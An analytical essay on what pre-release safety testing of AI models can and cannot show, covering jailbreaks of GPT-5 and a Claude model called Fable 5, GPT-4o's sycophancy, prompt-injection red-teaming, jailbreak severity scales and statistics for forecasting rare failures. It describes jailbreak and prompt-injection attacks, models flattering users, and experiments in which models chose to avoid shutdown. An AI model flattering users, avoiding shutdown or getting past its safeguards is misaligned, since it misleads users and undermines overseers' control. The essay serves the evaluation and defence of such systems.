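| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Good scores, no test for sycophancy, uneasy experts | The choice of tests and the decision to launch |
| Grok's posts and the launch of Grok 4 | xAI published no results at the time | The absence of public evidence |
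| Bing's long conversations | Extensive tests, apparently with too few long chats | The choice of tests |

Only the GPT-5 case is direct evidence against a test that covered what later failed. The GPT-4o case is partial evidence, because the user trial seemed to measure whether the update was good for people but measured whether they liked it. The other two cases are arguments for more testing or for publishing the tests.

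A defender of testing can take this sorting too far. After any failure, one could say that the developer had not run the right test, and if that excuse always worked, no failure could count against testing. A fairer question is whether the developer had reason to run the missing test before release. OpenAI's staff were already discussing sycophancy, and Microsoft knew that people would hold conversations with a chatbot, so neither company could claim that the danger was unforeseeable. When a danger really was unforeseeable, the failure does count against testing before release, because no developer could have prevented it by testing.

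The four cases also say nothing about how often tested models fail. People remember them because they went wrong in public.

### What a pass tells us

Tests can provide information even if some tested models fail after release. The strongest version of the objection is that these failures show the tests provide none, and a worked example with invented numbers shows where that inference goes wrong.

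Suppose developers build 200 safeguards, of which half are weak. A test passes 30% of the weak ones and 95% of the strong ones.

| | Weak | Strong | Total | Share that are weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Pass | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Fail | 70 | 5 | 75 | 93% |

A safeguard has a 50% chance of being weak before the test and a 24% chance if it passes. If developers release every model that passes, and attackers eventually break every weak safeguard, then 30 of the 125 released models fail in public. Without the test, developers would have released 100 models with weak safeguards instead of 30, even though critics could cite the 30 failures as evidence that safety tests don't work.

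If the test were worthless, weak and strong safeguards would pass at the same rate, and half of the models that passed would fail after release. To prove their point, critics therefore need to show that the released models fail about as often as they would if the test had not been used to select them. Counting failures among tested models doesn't show this. Nobody has good data for the comparison, because most leading models get some testing and their developers rarely publish how many versions failed it.

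The answer also depends on the numbers chosen:

| Safeguards weak before the test | Weak safeguards that pass | Strong safeguards that pass | Chance of weakness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 95% | 74% |

The test in the last row is as good as the one in the first, yet three-quarters of the models that pass it will fail after release. Most safeguards were weak before testing, so most of those that pass are weak too. A string of failures can come from bad tests or weak safeguards, and someone who sees only the failures can't tell which.

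For jailbreaks, the situation may be even worse than in the last row. If a safeguard is "weak" whenever some expert can find a way past it, then every system UK AISI has tested is weak, and passing an evaluation cannot change that. The strongest objection is right about whether GPT-5 could be jailbroken at all, because the answer was known before the tests began.

Tests are more useful for questions whose answers differ between models, such as how many hours an expert needs to jailbreak the model, whether the jailbreak unlocks one forbidden topic or all of them, and whether the developer will notice the attacker first. Recording only that testers broke every model leaves out the rise in jailbreaking time that Davies reported. But developers who report a pass without these details invite people to ask the yes-or-no question, and have no grounds to object to it.

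### How an informative test can still do harm

The worked example weakens the claim that tests are worthless more than the claim that they mislead. Someone who takes a pass as proof of safety believes there is no chance of weakness, when in the example the chance is 24%. Whether this mistake matters depends on what that person does next.

Suppose that, without a test, developers would offer all 200 models only to vetted customers. With the test, they give everyone access to the 125 that pass and withhold the other 75. Suppose also that a model with a weak safeguard causes one unit of harm when offered only to vetted customers and five when released to everyone.

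Without the test, the 100 weak safeguards allow 100 units of harm. With it, the 30 weak ones that pass allow 150 units. The test removes most of the weak safeguards, but the public is worse off because developers stop restricting the models that pass, and those restrictions prevented more harm than the test does. If developers had kept the restrictions, the harm would have been only 30 units. In this example, the test increases harm whenever a general release is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a restricted one.

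Real developers don't usually start from such caution. Without the test, they would often have made an untested general release, and in those cases the test helps. A general release can also do enough good to justify some extra harm. But as the example illustrates, a critic has to show not only that people overestimate what a pass means, but also that this leads them to do something more dangerous than they would have done otherwise. That probably happened when OpenAI let the good results on GPT-4o outweigh its experts' doubts.

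### Harm that nobody sees

In the first worked example, newspapers can report 30 failures, but they can't report what the 70 weak safeguards would have done, because the test prevented their release. The public record is therefore biased against testing, and would stay biased however good the tests became.

In GPT-5's case, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections, the hidden instructions that attackers use to hijack agents. They reported 47 findings, 10 of which OpenAI considered notable. OpenAI changed the safeguards before the release and planned further work on other risks. News reports covered the jailbreaks of August 8, but they could not cover an attack on someone's email that OpenAI had already blocked.

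Critics can fairly reply that a developer could defend any useless procedure by pointing to disasters that didn't happen, so whoever claims the benefit has to show it. The 10 issues are evidence that GPT-5 had faults, but not that anyone would have exploited them. Well-meaning users might also have found and reported them soon after the release. If so, testing prevented only the harm that attackers could have done in the meantime. A few extra days of exposure to sycophancy might matter little to most people, though perhaps a great deal to someone in a crisis. One successful request for help with a biological weapon could be enough to cause serious harm.

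Developers could supply better evidence than they do. They could publish each serious fault found before release, with the date of the repair and the result of a second test. They could also keep a copy of the unrepaired model in a closed environment and try every jailbreak that outsiders publish in the first month after release on both that copy and the released model. Attacks that work only on the unrepaired copy would show what the repairs had prevented, while those that work on both would show what the testers had missed.

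The closest existing evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared an older safeguard with its replacement. Their comparison gives some support to the claim that finding and fixing faults can make a system safer, but the attackers were working for the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 10 notable issues it had fixed by launch, or whether anyone tried the attacks again. OpenAI may well have prevented serious harm, but critics don't have to give it credit for that because it hasn't shown that it did.

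## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later, after the US government put export controls on it because of a reported jailbreak. It was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

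Like GPT-5, Claude Fable 5 was heavily tested and then jailbroken within days. But Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find ways past some of the safeguards. The dispute that followed was mainly about how much this jailbreak mattered, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that.

### What the tests had found

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and offered it only to a small group of partners. Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent everyone else from using those skills. Anthropic deliberately set the safeguard classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and admitted on launch day that they were "still stricter than would be ideal", as CyberScoop reported.

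Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives figures from the system card. In a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults, people made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular task that Anthropic described as simple and useful to defenders as well as attackers. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks. The testing company 10a Labs tried for 20 hours and failed to create ransomware with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, running behind Fable's safeguards.

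Anthropic knew of two narrow jailbreaks when it released Claude Fable 5, and it warned that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to ensure that jailbreaks were either narrow or took a lot of resources to develop, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring.

### Three days on the market

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, posting screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what were supposedly the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that getting past the model's trained refusals does not disable the classifiers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports both sides but no independent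 check of the screenshots.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told senior officials about this on June 11, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, which relays a report by Politico. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model. According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic.

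The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and by around 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

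The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody, including the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws.

### What is known of the government's reasons

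Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. HEAL Security reports that he relied on a 2018 export-control law and on a rule about products that might be diverted to military-intelligence use. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

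The administration's account comes mostly from a June 13 post on X by David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had jailbroken the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks also hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible.

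Unnamed officials gave other reasons. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised a national security concern, and they called the controls a last resort. A blog's retelling of the Politico report, *Inside the Whirlwind 24 Hours That Led the White House to Slap* (2026), adds that the National Security Agency reviewed those findings. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. It was unclear what evidence officials had for this, and Anthropic said they had never raised it with the company.

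These accounts are more compatible than they look. Anthropic complained about the letter, but it acknowledged in the same statement that the government had verbally described a potential jailbreak, so it had some idea of the problem. Politico reports that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, which fits Sacks's claim that Amodei would not withdraw the model. The two sides still disagree about how much warning the company got.

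None of this explains why officials thought the finding was dangerous enough to justify removing the model. They could reasonably have argued for suspending it first and investigating afterwards, since a suspension, unlike many cyberattacks, can be reversed. Fable 5 has Mythos-level skills behind its safeguards, outsiders had got past some of those safeguards within days, and nobody could be sure what the next attempt would unblock. But the argument depends on how likely it was that Amazon's method, or something close to it, would reach the dangerous skills, and the administration has published no evidence about that.

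### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that weaker models could do the same things, and that withdrawing a model over such a finding would stop the whole industry from releasing new ones.

Nothing published about Amazon's method suggests that it was universal in the sense used by Anthropic and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). But it worked on more than one flaw, so it was broader than a trick that works only once.

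Anthropic's *Statement* of June 12 describes the results as a small number of minor flaws that were already publicly known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, adds that the model had also produced the exploit code. Anthropic still classed the whole finding as borderline, among the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. That is hard to reconcile with a post after Fable's return, in which Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects its classifiers to block and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code may have been harmless, but it looks like the kind of output the safeguards were supposed to stop.

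The most important part of Anthropic's defence is its comparison with other models. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, an attacker who used Amazon's method gained nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

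The detailed results of this comparison come from Anthropic alone. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who has advised on an international export-control agreement, supported Anthropic's view after reading a copy of the research that the company gave her. She argued that the output was the work of finding, fixing and testing flaws that defenders do every day, but she had no independent access to the evidence. Dozens of practitioners signed an open letter which also claimed that other models could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. CyberScoop doesn't report whether any of them had tested this. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. The experts'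 support makes Anthropic's claim more credible, but less so than a published replication would.

If any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, Anthropic's warning about a halt to all releases is correct, because UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A standard that counted only reliable jailbreaks would stop some models and not others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest of four leading models and none in the two strongest.

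The administration may also have meant its standard to apply only to models with Mythos-level skills. That would answer the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which asks why the government put no similar controls on GPT-5.5 if the same method works there. GPT-5.5 had no such skills for a jailbreak to expose. Because the government never published a standard, other developers had to guess. Techzine described OpenAI as "seemingly spooked" into releasing GPT-5.6 in stages, but the general halt to releases never happened.

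Some critics wanted more regulation and objected to how the government had made the decision. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export controls on leading models might sometimes be justified, but wanted clear rules and consistent standards written into law. He also asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

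### The repair and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and Lutnick wrote of "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique Amazon had used. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company doesn't publish the number of trials or how much testers varied the technique. As with OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.6, a high success rate against one known attack is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop new ones.

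The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Users had already complained about the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. If the company is right that the jailbreak only gave access to routine defensive work, the repair made the model less useful to defenders and prevented very little harm. The repair makes much more sense if the officials were right, or if Anthropic thought they might be.

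CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, but only Anthropic's post gives CAISI's verdict. That may be because administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety. If Anthropic reports the verdict accurately, the government's own testers rated highly the same safeguards whose failure had led the government to act. Without CAISI's report, outsiders cannot tell what the researchers tested or whether they had reservations.

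Intrinsec, a security company, ran its own attacks on Fable 5 and could not get it to write malware or develop exploits, but did get it to write convincing phishing messages and ransom notes. Anthropic does not design its cyber classifiers to stop scams that involve no malware, so the safeguards may not have been meant to prevent some of these results.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials can attack both before a broad release. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the agencies and to notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks.

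### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

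The level depends on scores for four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
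| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can then raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops.

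Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that enabled a model to find it would have provided a large capability gain and been severe. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it.

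The same rule would settle the argument over Fable 5 in Anthropic's favour if weaker models could match everything Amazon obtained, because the capability gain would then be zero and it would not matter how easy the technique was to find or use. An official who rejected the comparison would give a different first score, and the other three axes would then count. Two sides using the scale could still reach opposite conclusions, but they would know to test the same tasks on other models, which in June they had to work out in phone calls under a deadline.

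### Objections and a later version

Measuring a jailbreak against other available tools is reasonable when a developer has to decide which fault to fix first, because blocking help that an attacker can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. But the score doesn't measure how much harm the attacker can do in total, and scores will fall as dangerous abilities spread.

In late September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, could automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In Anthropic's tests of exploits against the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56. A jailbreak that gave access to Mythos-level exploits would have scored high for capability gain in June but much lower by October, although the code it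 produced was just as dangerous. If every developer judges its own leaks against everyone else's, each can truthfully call its leaks minor, even though attackers can use any of them.

Techzine criticizes Anthropic for what it sees as an attempt to write the rules for the entire industry, beginning with the definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic does have an interest in these rules, because its most embarrassing jailbreak probably scores zero on the company's scale. It has published the rubric and asked for criticism, so outsiders can challenge the definitions. They will find it harder to challenge individual scores if developers keep the evidence private, as happened with Amazon's report.

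In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members include Anthropic and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a successor to the scale with wider backing. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Tom's Hardware called the two proposals "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one.

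The Forum also uses four axes, each scored from zero to three. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets a three for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as a version with no safeguards. To get a three for scope, it must work for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

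### Which claims survived

Amazon's finding affected Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 in different ways:

| Anthropic's claim | Effect of Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| No tester had found a universal jailbreak | Not contradicted, since no public account describes Amazon's method as universal |
| The safeguards were more effective than those of any earlier model | Not contradicted, because the finding included no comparison of safeguards |
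| Some narrow jailbreaks would get through | Confirmed |
| No jailbreak had yet succeeded on complex, realistic tasks | Weakened, though the flaws appear to have been simple |
| The safeguards kept the risk comparable to that of models already on the market | Disputed by officials; supported mainly by Anthropic's own comparison |

The finding did contradict the stronger belief that thousands of hours of red-teaming and an unusually wide safety margin would keep Fable 5 from producing any exploit code. Anthropic never promised that, but someone who heard only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak might well have assumed it. Within days, outsiders found a way past the safeguards that the tests had missed, which counts against the tests' coverage but is poor evidence that the safeguards as a whole were weak.

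The US government took part in the tests before release and could have agreed with Anthropic beforehand on which findings would justify withdrawing the model. Neither side has described such an agreement. The tests found narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic launched the model on the understanding that they were tolerable. Three days later, different officials saw a narrow jailbreak and decided it was unacceptable.

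## What a limited number of tests can show about rare failures

Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5 and missed the method that Amazon reported two days after the release. To judge how surprising that is, we need to know how rare a failure must be for a limited number of tests to probably miss it. The calculation is simplest for failures that occur at random in ordinary use, and it changes considerably when people look for failures on purpose.

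### The rule of three

A model's answers usually involve some randomness, so it can answer the same request safely a thousand times and harmfully the next. Take a failure that has the same probability p in every test, independently of the other tests. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be a remarkable coincidence, so a clean run is a reason to reject large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies:

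(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. This is an upper bound, and the true number may be far lower, even zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which equals three days of the service's traffic. These figures also assume that the test prompts resemble what users send.

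The 3/n approximation is too inaccurate for very small samples, which need the exact formula. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that its expert red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once. By the exact formula, one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. Testing each scenario once is a sensible way for experts to explore what a model can do, but it gives almost no information about how often the model would do it.

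In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of GPT-6 Astra's system card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That section includes the cyber evaluation in which Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems. No attempts in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, and none in 1,000 runs with a rate of 0.3%.

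A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The final classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues built had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 5.1 per million. If each attempt is an independent trial, the upper bound is about 24 per million, which is higher than the 18.7 per million measured for the previous system. The new system may well be more secure, but luck could explain the difference between 5.1 and 18.7.

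### Why testing alone cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers debated this problem in aircraft software long before chatbots. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argued that testing could not practically establish the reliability such software needs, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* reached much the same conclusion. The usual target for the most critical systems was about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

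Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who has no other evidence and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, a million test messages without a failure give only about an even chance that the next million will be free of failures, and a service with a billion messages a day handles a million in less than 90 seconds.

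Adding safeguards helps, but their combined miss rate can't be found simply by multiplying their individual rates. If two safeguards each miss one harmful request in 1,000, both will miss the same request only once in a million, provided their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli rejected this reasoning for separately written programs, because confirming that the programs fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the low rate directly. The objection also applies to AI safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its protections as layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, but an unusual encoding that confuses a model's trained refusals may also confuse the classifier.

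Neither paper concluded that testing was useless. Tests can show that a failure is fairly rare, which is enough for many faults in a chatbot. If a model gives a needlessly flattering answer once in 10,000 conversations, most people will never notice. The same rate would be alarming for usable help with a biological weapon. Showing that such a serious failure is rare enough takes more clean tests, so this is where evaluators are most likely to have too few.

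### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers measure how likely each request is to cause a failure, which lets them learn more from a limited number of requests. A pass-or-fail test treats two refused requests as equal, even if one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

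The method has five steps:

1. Choose a harmful behaviour and collect a sample of requests that might cause it, for example 1,000.
2. Estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Researchers can have the model answer the request many times and count the harmful answers, or they can calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model.
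3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of S, the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line.
5. Fit the line log S = a × score + b and extend it. For n requests in real use, set S to 1/n. The expected score of the worst request is then −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

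In an invented example, the worst request in 100 works once in a million tries and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Extending the line gives the last two rows:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast would still predict that at least one of the next 100,000 requests will produce a harmful answer fairly often. Jones and colleagues also use the same line to estimate what share of requests will exceed a chosen danger level, and how likely it is that the whole deployment will produce at least one harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single request produces one often, because many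 small probabilities add up.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. They had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

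The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% were off by a factor of ten at most, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. But the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02, so the largest errors must mostly involve tiny probabilities, where mistaking one in a billion for one in a trillion rarely changes a decision.

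Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to the whole sample instead of its extremes, did so in 72%.

Those tests counted only one exact harmful sentence per substance. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Haiku answer freely and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of its tries. They also tried it on misaligned actions, such as choosing to avoid shutdown, by giving a model multiple-choice questions under varied standing instructions. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer needs a forecast, when no instructions in the sample had made the model prefer the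 bad option.

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would mean generating a billion requests. Forecasting for a billion requests from a sample of 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They think the line would extend that far, which is plausible but untested. They also assumed that requests in real use come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't change their approach in response to the model.

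Two later papers build on this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each request's probability more efficiently. Its test set had 7,725 requests, with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. The researchers used 30% of the set to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and report that the approach can model the risk of unseen requests. But they were forecasting for only a little over twice as many requests as they had used, and the test was even easier if paraphrases of the same request ended up in both parts.

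*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method beyond language models and trains a model so that forecasts about it are more accurate. During training, the researchers randomly split the tasks into a small group and a large one that stands in for deployment. They fit a line to the worst scores in the small group, measure how badly it predicts the large group, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They accept an adjustment for a task only if it also lowers that task's risk, so the model can't become predictable by getting worse. That the researchers tried this training suggests that forecasts are not always dependable without it. Both papers simulate deployment with held-back tasks or requests, so they don't show how well a forecast would match the failures that actual customers encounter.

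### When people search for failures

Ordinary users run into failures by accident, while attackers keep trying until something works. If each jailbreak attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.001, a test team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of truthfully reporting that it found nothing. If the public then made a million attempts, at least one would almost certainly succeed, since the chance of them all failing is less than 10^-400.

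If a safeguard fails on average once in a million attempts, testers who make 1,000 attempts have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. If the public then makes a million attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the safeguard is 63%. A jailbreak in the first days after release is therefore weak evidence that the testers were careless.

A model with a near-perfect published score can still fail against an attacker who tries repeatedly. OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to instructions hidden in documents and web pages rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 of them for an even chance of succeeding at least once against the older model, and about 330 against Astra. That is a large improvement, but a program can make 330 attempts in an afternoon.

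OpenAI also runs a test that accounts for repeated attempts. Automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes a series of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score falls as n grows, so it shows how quickly protection declines with more attempts, which a single average does not show.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can make a given number of them more or less likely to find a failure. Attackers learn from refusals. Someone who notices that a model will discuss a topic in fiction, or that a classifier reacts to a particular word, has a better chance on the next attempt. Skilled testers learn too, so a thousand of their attempts may reveal more than a thousand by strangers. But a million people pasting in the same ten prompts from a forum are making only about ten different attempts.

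If one attempt in 1,000 produces a harmful answer and users don't share prompts that work, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. The first would come, on average, after 1,000 attempts. If the user who got it posted the prompt, and the prompt worked reliably, nearly everyone who copied it could succeed until the developer blocked it. The harm would then depend on how fast the prompt spread and how fast the developer reacted, which evaluators can't predict by counting attempts before release.

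For the same reason, the rule of three fails for deliberate attacks. Paid red-teamers made 569,000 unsuccessful queries against the two-stage classifier of Cunningham and colleagues, and the rule would put the chance that a query produces a universal jailbreak below about 5 in a million. But the outside experts who did find universal jailbreaks had better tools and tried different things, so the red-teamers' queries were a poor sample of theirs.

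### Measuring the effort

When red-teamers fail to break a safeguard, they show only that a certain amount of effort by certain people was not enough. More hours of the same work (OpenAI reported over 5,000 for GPT-5) wouldn't show that the safeguard is unbreakable. When they succeed, the time they needed is a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. Both results help a developer judge whether likely attackers could put in enough effort to break in.

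Anthropic's two trials of Constitutional Classifiers in the mid-2020s ended differently. Anthropic invited 405 people to a private bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a central estimate of 4,720. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some participants did extract harmful information. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the demonstration and that four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

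The two results are compatible even if the systems were equally strong. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random about once every 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would produce none 28% of the time. The true rate could also be several times higher or lower, because this one is estimated from a single success. The second system may still have been weaker, since the bounty prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions.

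UK AISI's figures give the time that its experts needed for a successful attack. The most detailed ones date from December 2025:

| What AISI compared | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Biological misuse and other harmful requests | 10 minutes (other requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

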